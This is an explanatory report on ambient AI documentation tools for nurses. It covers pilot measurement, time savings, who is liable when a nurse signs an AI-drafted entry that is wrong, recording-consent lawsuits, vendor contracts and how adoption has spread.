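Randomized trials have had mixed results. In one that compared two scribes with usual documentation, Rotenstein and colleagues report that one product reduced documentation time by 9.5% and the other did not. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, notes some improvement in burnout-related measures with both. Before its nursing trial, the University of Wisconsin ran a 24-week stepped-wedge trial of a scribe with 66 clinicians, according to Rethinking Clinical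 Trials. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes what appears to be the same trial and reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day and clinicians felt less exhausted.

Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the five-system study, doubts that such modest time savings fully explain the drop in burnout (Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*). Perhaps correcting a draft is easier than remembering a whole visit at the end of the day, even if it takes nearly as long. A hospital that wants to reduce exhaustion should therefore measure it directly rather than rely on minutes saved.

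### How to measure a pilot

Before the tool arrives, the hospital needs several weeks of data from the wards that will get it and from similar wards that won't, because documentation time often changes even without a new tool. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time in notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, while nonusers at the same organization went from 5.0 to 4.7. Subtracting the nonusers' 18-second drop from the users' 30-second drop leaves an estimated saving of 12 seconds per visit.

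Hospitals should choose at random which wards get the tools first. Hatfield reports for HealthLeaders that a speaker at a 2026 nursing leadership conference recommended running pilots on stable wards that are already engaged with innovation. Pilots on those wards are good for finding faults in a new product, but they are a poor way to predict how much time it will save on a ward with high turnover and many agency nurses. If managers choose the pilot wards themselves, they should compare them with wards that are just as stable.

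The analysis should average the time saved across every nurse who received the tool, even those who stopped using it, because the hospital pays for all of them. In the German study, only 18 of the 44 nurses observed afterwards named the app as their main way of documenting, although three quarters used it daily.

An EHR log alone can't measure the time saved. When values arrive from a phone, time in the flowsheet may fall even if the nurse spends just as long as before, now speaking, waiting for the draft and correcting it. Observers employed by the hospital or a university, not the vendor, should time all these steps on a sample of shifts, using the same definitions before and after the tool is introduced. They should also record how many patients each nurse has, how sick the patients are, and how many arrive or leave during the shift.

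The hospital should count unpaid as well as paid overtime. In the Stanford emergency department described earlier, an AI scribe reduced documentation during the shift by 73 seconds per patient but was associated with nine more seconds per patient afterward (*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*). The net saving is still clear, but a physician with 20 patients would go home three minutes later. The hospital can check for unpaid overtime among nurses by comparing their clock-out times in payroll data with the times they were charting in the EHR.

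The invented figures below show how much these details can matter.

| Minutes per shift | Tool wards, before | Tool wards, after | Comparison wards, before | Comparison wards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making entries during the shift | 96 | 72 | 95 | 90 |
| Checking and correcting | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Charting after the shift | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 108 | 90 | 107 | 102 |

A vendor that measured only the time spent on entries on the tool wards would report 24 minutes saved. Including time spent on checking and overtime reduces the saving to 18 minutes. Subtracting the five minutes that the comparison wards also saved leaves 13.

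Faster charting is worth little if nurses record less, so the hospital should run its accuracy audit on the same shifts and count how many required entries, such as a new pain score after a painkiller, are present and on time. It should also measure the delay between an observation and its entry. Mercy reports that this delay fell by 21%, which could help colleagues even if the nurse saved no time.

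A small pilot can easily miss a small saving. For a comparison of the same nurses before and after, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a saving of *d* minutes is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the change across nurses. The German results imply that *s* is about 23 minutes when observers watch each nurse for one shift before and one after. With that value, the hospital would need about 19 nurses to detect a saving of 15 minutes, but 166 to detect a saving of five. With a comparison group, it would need twice as many nurses in each group, and still more because nurses on the same ward resemble each other. Using EHR logs from many shifts reduces the random variation, so a sensible pilot combines logs for every nurse with observation of a smaller sample.

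The pilot should also run for more than eight weeks, so that nurses can learn the tool and the novelty can wear off. Ronquillo calls for studies of at least 12 months, and a hospital could keep collecting the cheaper measures for that long, even after the observers have left.

### Where the minutes go

Vendors and hospitals usually say that saved time goes back to patients. The best direct evidence is about physicians. In Tan (2026), *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers timed 169 outpatient consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. With the scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes per patient instead of 5.3, and the share of time with eye contact rose from 70% to 77%. Neither the consultation nor the total time per patient became significantly shorter, so the clinicians seem to have spent most of the saved time with the patient.

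A ward nurse, by contrast, saves time in pieces of a few seconds or minutes, and a call light or a colleague's question can easily use up each one. Schwabe and colleagues suggest that nurses could spend the time on residents, coordination or breaks, but they didn't measure how nurses used it, and Rotenstein and colleagues didn't measure this for their clinicians either. Mercy reports a 4.5% rise in patient satisfaction, which fits with more attention from nurses but could have other causes. There seems to be no evidence about breaks, although an observer could easily record whether a nurse got her full break.

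There is slightly more evidence on overtime. Mercy's figures include a 29% reduction in "incremental overtime", which probably means the minutes nurses stay past the end of a shift. The size of the saving is hard to judge without the original number of minutes. If nurses used to stay 14 minutes late, they would now leave about four minutes earlier. Even a saving of that size is uncertain, because after-hours work did not change significantly among the clinicians at the five health systems.

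Finally, managers could give each nurse more patients. In the five-system study, clinicians with a scribe saw about half a visit more per week, although none of the organizations required extra visits in return for the tool. Hospital nurses, however, don't decide how many patients they are assigned. None of the nursing studies reports whether assignments changed.

The measured savings can't justify a larger assignment. At Bon Secours, a nurse with 4.5 patients has 160 minutes of a 12-hour shift for each of them, including everything she does away from the bedside. If she saves 20.6 minutes, each patient needs about 155 minutes, and the number she could care for at the same standard becomes:

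720 / 155.4 ≈ 4.6 patients

That is about an eighth of an additional patient. A hospital would have to combine the time saved by 35 nurses to free one full shift, which it can't do because their free minutes come at different times on different wards.

Staffing could also change without an explicit decision. National Nurses United, an American nurses' union, describes a system that analyzes nurses' charting every four to five hours and predicts how many nurses the next shift will need. Nurses complain that it misses both care they haven't had time to chart and care the EHR doesn't capture. More timely charting could make such forecasts fairer. But if an ambient tool leaves out care that nurses give without speaking, a ward could look less busy than it is and get fewer nurses.

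Wells and Park (2026) argue in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a critical report from the AI Now Institute, that little is known about whether AI tools save health care providers money, or who bears the costs. For documentation tools, the arithmetic supports their doubt about savings. A nurse who works 13 shifts a month and saves 20.6 minutes per shift gains about four and a half hours a month. At an assumed labor cost of $60 an hour, that time is worth $268, a figure a vendor may well use in its business case. But the hospital pays for the nurse's shift either way, so it saves cash only on overtime. If five of the 20.6 minutes saved per shift come off overtime paid at time and a half, the hospital saves about $98 a month per nurse, before the cost of the software.

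The other minutes may still be worth buying, for the patients' sake or the nurses'. Before the pilot, the hospital and its nurses should agree on how the saved time will be used, and the hospital should then measure that use directly. It should also keep the number of patients per nurse fixed during the pilot. If nurses are assigned more patients, nobody will be able to tell how much time the tool saved, and nurses will have good reason to stop helping it succeed.

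## Who answers for a wrong entry

The nurse who signs an entry usually has to answer for it first, even if AI drafted it. The hospital that chose the tool and the vendor that sold it may also be responsible, but how much depends on who is investigating, and few of the rules on responsibility mention AI.

An invented case shows the differences. At 14:05 a nurse gives a patient with a broken hip 5 mg of oxycodone. Hospital policy requires a new pain score and a check for drowsiness within an hour, because opioids can slow breathing. At 14:50 the nurse dictates 14 entries and adds, "I'll recheck her pain at three." Then she leaves to answer another patient's alarm. The software records her plan as a finding: pain 3 out of 10 at 15:00, patient awake and comfortable. At 15:20 the nurse signs all 14 entries in 20 seconds, which clears the reminder to reassess the patient. A colleague covering the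 nurse's break sees the score and doesn't look in on the patient. At 16:15 he finds the patient barely breathing, and she survives with brain damage.

The software's mistake is realistic, since one AI scribe in the Composo audit recorded a planned test as done. The nurse made two mistakes. She missed the check, and she signed a statement saying she had done it, so her colleague had no reason to think anything was missing.

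| Who investigates | Main question | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing board | Was the nurse careless or dishonest? | Reprimand, probation, loss of her license |
| Malpractice court | Did carelessness cause the injury? | Damages, usually paid by the hospital or an insurer |
| Employer | Did she break a policy that she could realistically follow? | Retraining, dismissal, changes to the tool |
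| Medicare or another payer | Did the false entry affect a payment, and did the hospital know? | Repayment, penalties |
| Hospital's and vendor's lawyers | Who agreed to bear the loss? | The vendor pays part of it, or nothing |

### What nursing regulators require

Ontario has the clearest rule. The College of Nurses of Ontario, the province's nursing regulator, put a new documentation standard into force on February 1, 2026, and explains it in *Spotlight on Documentation* (2026). The accountable nurse must review, verify and correct AI-generated text before it becomes part of the permanent record. The finished entry must meet the same standard as one she wrote herself, and she may use only tools that her employer has approved. The college warns that an AI scribe might miss details such as why a patient is on a heart monitor, and expects the nurse to add them. Under this standard, the nurse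 in the example is clearly at fault.

American rules are less specific. *Regulating at the AI frontier*, by Galatzan, Johnson and colleagues, reviewed AI legislation in every state up to March 31, 2025. Twelve states had enacted laws relevant to health care, but only six of these dealt directly with nursing or the delivery of care. Five states had bills to protect nurses' professional judgment from AI, but none had passed. Minnesota's bill, for example, would stop hospitals from using technology that limits a nurse's independent judgment. That might prevent a hospital from making nurses accept drafts, but it wouldn't settle who answers for a draft that a nurse accepts by mistake. An Illinois bill would add a definition of artificial intelligence to the state's nursing law.

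*Advancing nursing regulation in the digital era* (Zhong, Spector and colleagues, 2025) says that AI guidelines specific to nursing "remain scarce" in the United States. Most of the team work for the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which brings together the boards that license American nurses, so they are well placed to know.

The American Nurses Association, a professional body with no power over licenses, held a meeting of experts in April 2026 and published their conclusions (American Nurses Association, 2026). According to HIT Consultant (2026), the report names automation bias as a main risk to patients and states that nurses remain the final accountable decision-makers. It also calls for AI literacy to become a core skill for every registered nurse. Training may help nurses recognize typical errors, but it doesn't give them more time to check for them.

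American nurses can still be held responsible for a wrong entry, despite the lack of AI rules. Medicare requires the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service to authenticate the hospital's entry about it, and state boards already discipline nurses for inaccurate records. But no rule specifies how carefully American nurses must check an AI draft.

### Would a nursing board call it falsification?

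A nursing board can act even if the patient comes to no harm. In the process American Nurse described in 2023, the board may ask only for a written statement, or it may interview witnesses and hold a hearing, depending on the state and the allegation. It can fine, reprimand or suspend a nurse, put her on probation or revoke her license, and the discipline becomes public. Statutes of limitation don't apply, so a nurse may first hear of an allegation years later.

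In a 2020 analysis by the Nurses Service Organization, cited in the same article, half of the documentation allegations involved fraudulent or falsified records. Another 29% involved a failure to document care that regulators require, and 13% involved records that didn't accurately reflect the care.

AI makes it harder to tell a falsified record from an inaccurate one. A nurse who types a pain score for a check she never made almost certainly knows it is false, but if software drafts the score, she may sign it without noticing. A board therefore has to decide whether the nurse lied or failed to read the entry, and a nurse who did lie can blame the software.

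The investigators should check how the nurse handled other drafts. If she normally opens each entry and corrects mistakes, this one was probably a lapse. If she signs every batch within seconds, she is repeatedly attesting to things she hasn't checked, which is serious even if she doesn't mean to deceive anyone. They should also ask what she did when she discovered the error. Reporting it at once and adding a dated correction would count in her favor, while quietly changing the score would make a careless entry look dishonest.

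Galatzan and colleagues note that many states' nursing laws don't account for decisions that people share with software. They want nursing boards to distinguish a nurse's misjudgment from a system failure and to set principles for these shared decisions. In their view, the nurse should still be legally and ethically accountable. They also suggest that boards may expect evidence of how a nurse documented AI's part in her care. Software should record this by marking the entries it drafted, because a nurse can't reliably remember months later which ones she typed.

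### What the patient has to prove in court

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove four things:

- **Duty.** The nurse owed the patient proper care. This is obvious here, because she was the patient's nurse.
- **Breach.** She did less than a reasonably careful nurse would have done. Missing the reassessment and signing a false one both qualify, and the hospital's own one-hour policy would be strong evidence.
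- **Causation.** The breach led to the injury. A dose of oxycodone takes full effect after about an hour, so a check at 15:00 would probably have found the patient drowsy. If she had been alert until 16:00, the hospital could argue that the missed check made no difference.
- **Damage.** The patient suffered an injury for which the court can award money.

The false entry strengthens the patient's case on causation, because the colleague can testify that he would have looked in if the reminder had still been on the screen. It also damages the rest of the defense, because jurors who learn that one entry describes a check that never took place have reason to doubt all the others. Years later, the record may be the only good evidence of what the nurse did. The American Nurse article gives a first-hand account of having to answer a lawyer's questions about a patient the nurse had looked after five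 years earlier.

The hospital would probably pay most of the damages, because American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. The patient could also sue the hospital for its own negligence if it bought the tool without testing it, ignored earlier errors or left the ward so short of staff that nobody could check drafts.

CNA and NSO's *Artificial Intelligence and Implications for Nursing Practice* (2026) states that the full scope of nurses' liability "remains uncertain", because case law and technology are both changing. CNA insures nurses, and NSO administers the policies. A nurse could face a claim for relying too much on AI recommendations, but also for overriding warnings or failing to act on risks that AI has identified. These examples come from tools that advise on treatment. A documentation error is simpler for a court to judge, because the question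 is whether the nurse did a specific task, such as reassessing a patient's pain.

The insurers advise nurses to make sure AI-assisted records are complete and reflect their own reasoning, and warn against entering inaccurate data to silence a prompt. In the example, the software did much the same thing when its draft cleared the reminder. A hospital can prevent this by keeping the reminder active until the nurse enters or separately confirms the new score.

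### Audio, drafts and edit histories as evidence

CNA and NSO warn that AI outputs and related documentation may be discoverable, meaning that one side in a lawsuit would have to hand them over to the other if they are relevant. With an AI tool, that evidence can include much more than the signed record. In the example, some of it would help the nurse and some would hurt her.

| Evidence | What it would show | How long to keep it |
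|---|---|---|
| Audio | The nurse planned a check but never reported a score | A short fixed period, unless something goes wrong |
| Unedited draft | The software supplied the score | As long as the signed record |
| Edit history | The nurse signed 14 entries in 20 seconds | As long as the signed record |

The retention periods are suggestions, not legal rules. Medicare requires hospitals to keep medical records for at least five years, and many states require longer, but it is less clear whether a draft or a recording is part of the record.

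One of the first court rulings on this question was *Raphael v. Mantei*, in which a Washington state trial judge decided in 2026 that the state's health records law doesn't entitle patients to the audio from an AI scribe. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that the judge considered the audio administrative and compared it to handwritten notes. The decision doesn't bind courts in other states. It also concerned a patient's right to see records, not discovery in a malpractice suit, so it may not keep recordings out of court.

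Some hospitals would rather delete the audio and the draft quickly. This protects patients' privacy, limits what a hacker could steal and leaves less for an opposing lawyer to find. But it removes the best evidence that the software made the mistake. Without that evidence, the nurse in the example could not easily show that she never claimed to have checked the patient, and she would appear to have invented a score.

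It is better to keep the draft and edit history, because they are small and contain little that isn't already in the chart. Audio is more sensitive, since it may include family conversations and visitors' voices. The hospital can delete the audio on a fixed schedule once it finishes its accuracy checks. If a patient is harmed, someone must stop the deletion at once, because courts can penalize a party that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. The hospital should test in advance whether its vendor can stop the deletion at night or on a weekend.

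EHRs log who opened or changed an entry and when, and American courts have ordered hospitals to hand over such logs in malpractice cases. But the EHR may log only when the nurse filed the entry, and the draft and her corrections may exist only on the vendor's servers. With Microsoft's tool, for instance, the link between each value and the transcript disappears after filing. A hospital should find out which records remain after filing and who can retrieve them.

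If the log shows that the nurse had the screen open for 20 seconds, she didn't have time to read 14 entries properly. But five minutes doesn't prove that she read them, because she may have put the phone down to help someone.

### Lawsuits over recording without consent

The lawsuits over AI scribes that have attracted the most attention so far concern privacy. Patients allege that health systems recorded them without permission. None of the cases below seems to have led to a judgment or settlement yet.

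In November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego over its use of Abridge, an AI scribe. *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that he learned his July appointment had been recorded when he read the notes from it. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that, according to the complaint, Sharp began using the tool that April. The patient wants to represent others in a class action.

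He also alleges that Sharp's records falsely stated that patients had consented. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists a second California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*, with the same allegation. If the allegation is true, these notes are the closest real counterpart to the invented pain score, because they are signed records of something that never happened. A template could easily produce this error by adding a consent statement to every note. The scribe in the Stanford emergency department drafted a similar statement for physicians to sign. The nurse, not the tool, should write the consent statement, after the patient has consented.

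On April 8, 2026, three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California, also over the use of the AI scribe Abridge, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. In their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), the patients say they discussed sensitive medical matters without knowing that the system was capturing their conversations. Their legal grounds include California's privacy and medical confidentiality laws and the federal Wiretap Act, according to Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026).

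More cases followed in November 2026. Plaintiffs in a class action argue that health care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). In Ohio, a parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital, claiming that nobody mentioned the recording and that Abridge used patients' conversations to improve its products. The hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations (*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

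HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy, doesn't settle these cases. According to HIPAA Journal, the law doesn't require patients' consent for this use if the health system has a suitable agreement with the vendor. State recording laws can be stricter. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to being recorded, while federal law and many states, including Ohio, require only one participant's agreement. The Dayton case may therefore depend more on what happened to the recordings than on who agreed to make them.

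The amounts can grow quickly. The Sharp lawsuit cites damages of $5,000 per violation, according to Sisson, in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*. If a ward made 20 recordings a day without valid consent, and a court counted each as a violation, one month would cost:

20 × 30 × $5,000 = $3 million

Consent is also harder to manage on a ward than in a clinic. A roommate, a visiting daughter and a physiotherapist may all speak during one recording, and some patients are too confused to consent. A form the patient signs at admission doesn't cover later visitors. Patients also need to know what they are agreeing to. At Kaiser Permanente, clinicians must ask before using the scribe, but several told The Markup that the consent process doesn't explain how the information is handled (*Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, 2026).

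Dictating outside the room avoids most of these problems because only the nurse speaks, but local rules may still require consent. The College of Nurses of Ontario's *Can Nurses Use Artificial Intelligence Tools to Document Client Care?* requires nurses to get informed consent whenever AI records, transcribes or documents any part of an encounter. Read literally, this includes dictation afterwards. The college's other guidance mentions consent only for scribes that actively listen, so Ontario hospitals should ask which version applies.

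### When a wrong entry becomes a false claim

The invented pain score probably wouldn't interest Medicare's fraud investigators. Medicare pays for most hospital stays with a fixed amount that depends mainly on the patient's diagnoses and procedures, and one pain score wouldn't change it. Entries that affect payment, such as the time an infusion stops or an answer in a nursing home assessment, carry more risk.

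The False Claims Act, a federal law, applies when someone knowingly submits a false claim for government money and the false information matters to the payment. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. A hospital that makes an honest mistake isn't liable under this law, but it still has to return the money.

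Suppose a documentation tool often records infusions as ending too late, and a hospital overcharges Medicare by $50 on each of 2,000 claims. At first, this is a $100,000 mistake. If the hospital's auditors report the problem and managers keep billing, that may count as reckless disregard. In that case, the law triples the damages to $300,000 and adds a penalty for every claim. At the 2025 minimum of roughly $14,000 per claim, the penalties alone could reach $28 million. Actual settlements are usually far smaller, but the possible penalties give hospitals good reason to settle.

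Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, so managers who skip audits to avoid finding errors may not be protected. It is safer to audit, correct the claims and repay Medicare, which generally requires providers to return an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it. Employees also have a financial incentive to report fraud, because a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf can receive a share of the money recovered. A nurse who has complained for months that the tool enters made-up stop times would be a convincing witness.

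### What the vendor's contract covers

After the patient's injury, the hospital might try to recover part of its loss from the vendor. Health software contracts commonly make this difficult by describing the output as a draft, holding the customer responsible for clinician review, and capping what the vendor has to pay. In the example, the vendor would point out that the nurse signed the entry.

Suppose the hospital pays the vendor $600,000 a year, the contract caps liability at one year's fees, and the patient wins $5 million. Even if the hospital proves that the software caused the entire loss, it can recover only $600,000, or 12% of the award.

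The nurse isn't a party to this contract and may never see it. The patient isn't bound by it either and could sue the vendor directly. She would have to persuade the court that the vendor owed her a duty or that the software was a defective product, and courts have not always treated software as a product.

The hospital has the most influence before it signs. It should ask for:

- a higher cap, or none, for injuries caused by known defects and for misuse of recordings
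- a promise to report serious errors that other customers have found
- notice before the vendor changes the model, with time to test the new version
- access to audio, drafts and edit histories, and a way to stop their deletion
- a ban on training with patients' conversations unless the hospital and the patients have agreed
- the vendor's cooperation if a nurse has to defend herself before a board or court

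A large health system can probably get most of these terms. A small nursing home may have to accept the standard contract. If so, it should use the tool only for entries where a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone.

### Is documentation software a medical device?

Most documentation tools probably don't count as medical devices, for which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence of safety before sale and reports of injuries afterwards. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative support from the definition of a device. It also excludes software that stores, transfers, converts or displays patient records, if it meets several conditions. One is that the software isn't intended to interpret or analyze the records to diagnose or treat patients.

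Congress wrote these exclusions before LLMs could draft a record. A tool that enters a score the nurse stated fits them fairly well. A tool that chooses the score itself is interpreting, and if it then recommends another dose, it is giving clinical advice. Some advisory software is also exempt from regulation, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A vendor could therefore turn a documentation tool into a regulated medical device by adding features.

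A hospital should ask the vendor for its written position on each function, particularly any that infers a score or suggests an action. If the vendor says the product only takes notes, the hospital can switch off the functions that do more. "Not a device" means that the FDA hasn't reviewed the product, so the hospital's own testing and the nurse's check may be the only safeguards.

### Should the nurse carry the risk?

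There is a good argument for holding the signer responsible. Only the nurse knows whether she went back to the patient at 15:00. If nurses could disown entries that software drafted, colleagues couldn't rely on a signature and would have to ask about every value. The rule is also simple and gives nurses a reason to read drafts before signing them.

Galatzan and colleagues note that nurses can be held responsible for the results of AI that they didn't design, don't fully understand or have no authority to override. A nurse can override a documentation tool by correcting the draft, but only if she has time to find the error. Careful checking takes longer than vendors' demonstrations suggest. Checking 250 drafted entries at five seconds each takes about 21 minutes, roughly as much time as nurses at Bon Secours Mercy Health saved per shift. If that figure doesn't already account for careful checking,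 the checking would use up the saving.

Even a careful nurse will sign some errors. Suppose software drafts 250 entries per shift, 5% of them are wrong, and she catches 95% of those:

250 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.6 wrong entries signed per shift

In this invented example, a nurse who works 156 shifts a year will sign almost 100 wrong entries. Nurses also make mistakes when they type entries themselves. But no employer could expect a nurse to catch more than 95% of errors, so it makes no sense to treat each one she misses as her personal failure.

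The two sides are partly talking about different errors. Even a conscientious nurse can miss a urine output recorded as 150 instead of 115. A false statement that she examined a patient is much easier for her to recognize, because it describes her own actions. She should answer for signing that statement if she had a realistic chance to read it. The hospital should answer for wrongly transcribed numbers that get past a reasonable check, and for buying a tool that can record an examination nobody reported.

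Discipline against a nurse's license is a bigger problem than damages. The employer or an insurer usually pays the damages, and a contract can shift some of the cost to the vendor, but nobody can serve a suspension for the nurse. If the nursing board considers only who signed the entry, the nurse may bear the most lasting consequence even when the hospital and the vendor share the damages.

The employer's own investigation should therefore begin with conditions on the ward. If the logs show that most nurses sign a batch of 14 entries in under a minute, dismissing one of them won't protect future patients. The hospital should ask whether it required the tool, how many patients the nurse had that afternoon, and whether anyone had reported similar errors. If the nurse's colleagues normally find time to read their drafts and she never does, the case for disciplining her is stronger. Boards should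 ask for the same information.

Several proposals would spread the responsibility more evenly. CNA and NSO advise nurse leaders to test tools in small pilots, analyze in advance how they might fail, audit their output and include AI errors in incident reporting. Galatzan and colleagues suggest that boards use model documentation and auditing tools from the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health care group, as evidence of how well a product works. A nurse could then show that her tool was known to record planned actions as completed. These proposals would help nurses more if hospitals had to disclose this evidence, because a nurse under investigation can't easily obtain a vendor's test results.

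A hospital doesn't have to wait for legislators or boards. Before introducing a tool, it can put these commitments in writing:

- Nurses get paid time to check drafts, and managers count it when they set workloads.
- A nurse may refuse to use the tool for an entry, or on a shift when she can't check it properly.
- The hospital doesn't punish nurses for honest errors that they report promptly.
- The tool never drafts an assessment that the nurse hasn't reported making.
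- If a patient or board blames a nurse for an error in a draft, the hospital gives her the logs and pays for her legal defense, unless she acted dishonestly or recklessly.

Paid checking time is the most expensive commitment, and it is the one that makes it reasonable to hold nurses responsible for the entries they sign. If the hospital can't afford the time, it should have the tool draft fewer entries.

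## Why health care adopts these tools slowly

American hospitals took about ten years to move to EHRs, but most of them switched within a four-year span, around the time the federal government began paying them to do so. Physicians have since adopted AI scribes quickly without a comparable subsidy. Nursing tools are behind mainly because vendors started selling them about five years later, and because they are harder for hospitals to pay for and install.

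### How EHRs and barcodes spread

*Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026), a series from the federal office for health IT, gives the share of hospitals with a basic EHR, a system for storing patient information, entering orders and viewing test results.

| Year | Hospitals with a basic EHR |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% |
| 2010 | 16% |
| 2012 | 44% |
| 2014 | 76% |
| 2016 | 88% |
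| 2018 | 98% |

The share rose by 3.5 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2010. Payments under the HITECH Act began in 2011, and from 2010 to 2014 the share rose by 15 points a year. By May 2016, 4,924 hospitals had received $20.6 billion, or about $4.2 million each, according to Healthcare Innovation. From 2015, clinicians who did not take part lost some of their Medicare and Medicaid payments, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*.

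Some hospitals would have bought EHRs anyway. University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) describes a study that compared hospitals that could receive the money with hospitals that could not. Yearly adoption rose from 3.2% to 14.2% in the first group and from 0.1% to 3.3% in the second. Subtracting one increase from the other gives the estimated effect of the payments:

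(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 percentage points a year

The estimate is rough because the hospitals without payments were mostly specialist ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, and may have had less use for the software on sale. Still, the payments probably account for much of the speed of adoption.

In the federal series, the adoption rate also depends heavily on how adoption is defined. In 2012, 91% of hospitals reported having government-certified EHR software, but only 44% had a system that met the definition of a basic EHR. The same caution applies to claims about AI adoption, since a hospital can own licenses for a tool that few nurses use.

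Barcode scanning at the bedside took longer. *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice* reports that 1.5% of American hospitals used it in 2002 and 92.6% in 2016. Hospitals first needed barcodes on drug packages, which a 2004 FDA rule required for most hospital drugs. Federal money helped later. From 2014, hospitals in the second stage of the EHR program had to track more than 10% of medication orders with barcodes or similar technology. Most of the growth probably came before that, because hospitals could see that scanning prevented errors.

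### Scribes spread without a subsidy

The American Medical Association's 2026 survey found that 81% of physicians use AI, according to *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026). The share was 38% in the association's 2023 survey. Both figures cover all kinds of AI, including tools for looking up research, and there seems to be no equally good national figure for AI scribes alone.

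Scribes can spread quickly within a health system. Cleveland Clinic began offering one to its American outpatient clinicians in spring 2025. Use was voluntary, and within 15 weeks more than 4,000 of 6,000 eligible physicians and advanced practice providers were using it. They may not have used it for most of their patients; most adopters in the five-system study of scribes didn't.

A scribe is also easier to adopt than an EHR, since one physician can start using it while colleagues keep typing their notes. A hospital has to move whole departments to an EHR together, because everyone reads and writes the same record.

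### Why nurses had to wait

Nuance, which Microsoft later bought, began selling an ambient tool for physicians in 2020. In November 2025, Microsoft and Mercy in St. Louis announced what they described as the first commercially available ambient AI for nurses. They developed it with other health systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mercy, Microsoft to develop AI tool to ease nursing documentation*. Epic also started with physicians. Mount Sinai Medical Center in Florida, where physicians already had Epic's tool, was only the fourth health system in the country to offer it to inpatient nurses. In September 2026, Oracle, another EHR company, announced that American nurses could use its AI agent to search charts by voice and generate summaries (Hughes, 2026, *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool*).

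Part of the delay is financial. A physician's note supports a bill, and Medicare pays more for an office visit if the note shows a more complex decision or a longer visit. A physician who finishes notes sooner can also see more patients. By contrast, hospitals usually charge for nursing as part of the room, and Medicare's fixed payment for a stay covers nursing care. Better nursing records can affect some payments, such as those for infusions, but most flowsheet entries bring in no extra money.

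The financial gains reported so far are smaller for ward nurses than for the clinicians in the five-system study. With a scribe, those clinicians handled about half a visit more per week, or two a month. At an assumed $125 per visit, that is $250 a month in revenue. The comparable figure for a ward nurse was about $98 a month, and only if a quarter of the time saved reduced her overtime.

Hospitals also need more licenses for nurses. To keep one nursing position filled around the clock, a hospital needs 168 hours of work a week. If each nurse works 36 hours, that takes:

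168 / 36 ≈ 4.7 nurses

A vendor that charges per user will therefore bill almost five times for a position that only one nurse fills at a time. A hospital should ask for a price per bed or per nurse on duty.

The best financial argument for a nursing tool is that it might keep nurses from leaving. Suppose a license costs $1,200 a year per nurse and replacing a nurse costs $60,000. The tool would pay for itself if it prevented one resignation a year for every 50 nurses, but nobody has shown that these tools reduce turnover.

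Nursing tools are also harder to install because they have to fit each hospital's own flowsheet rows. They need permission to write to the EHR, so they depend on the company that sells it. The American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* describes tests in which nurses used Epic's phone app to record conversations, while Microsoft and the scribe company Abridge worked with Epic on the AI. Epic now offers its own tool, so it competes with vendors that need access to its software.

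Hospital rooms add noise, roommates and visitors. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, says that in a child's room the software has to distinguish the patient from family. He also says some AI companies employ physicians but no nurses. This may help explain why the first products suited clinic visits so well.

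### What the surveys measure

Four surveys from 2026 give very different figures for nurses' use of AI. The publisher Elsevier, which sells AI tools to clinicians, surveyed 692 nurses and 2,065 physicians from 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* reports that 41% of the nurses and 57% of the physicians used AI at work. The consulting firm McKinsey, which advises hospitals on technology, surveyed 521 American nurses in February and March, according to its *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing*.

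Incredible Health, a company that matches nurses with employers, surveyed 2,240 American nurses. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* says that the share using AI rose from 15% in 2025 to 44% in 2026. The nursing website Nurse.org published the lowest figure in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*.

| Survey | What it counted | Nurses |
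|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Any use in daily work | 77% |
| Incredible Health | Use of AI | 44% |
| Elsevier | Use of AI tools for work | 41% |
| Nurse.org | Personal use at work in the past 30 days | 25% |

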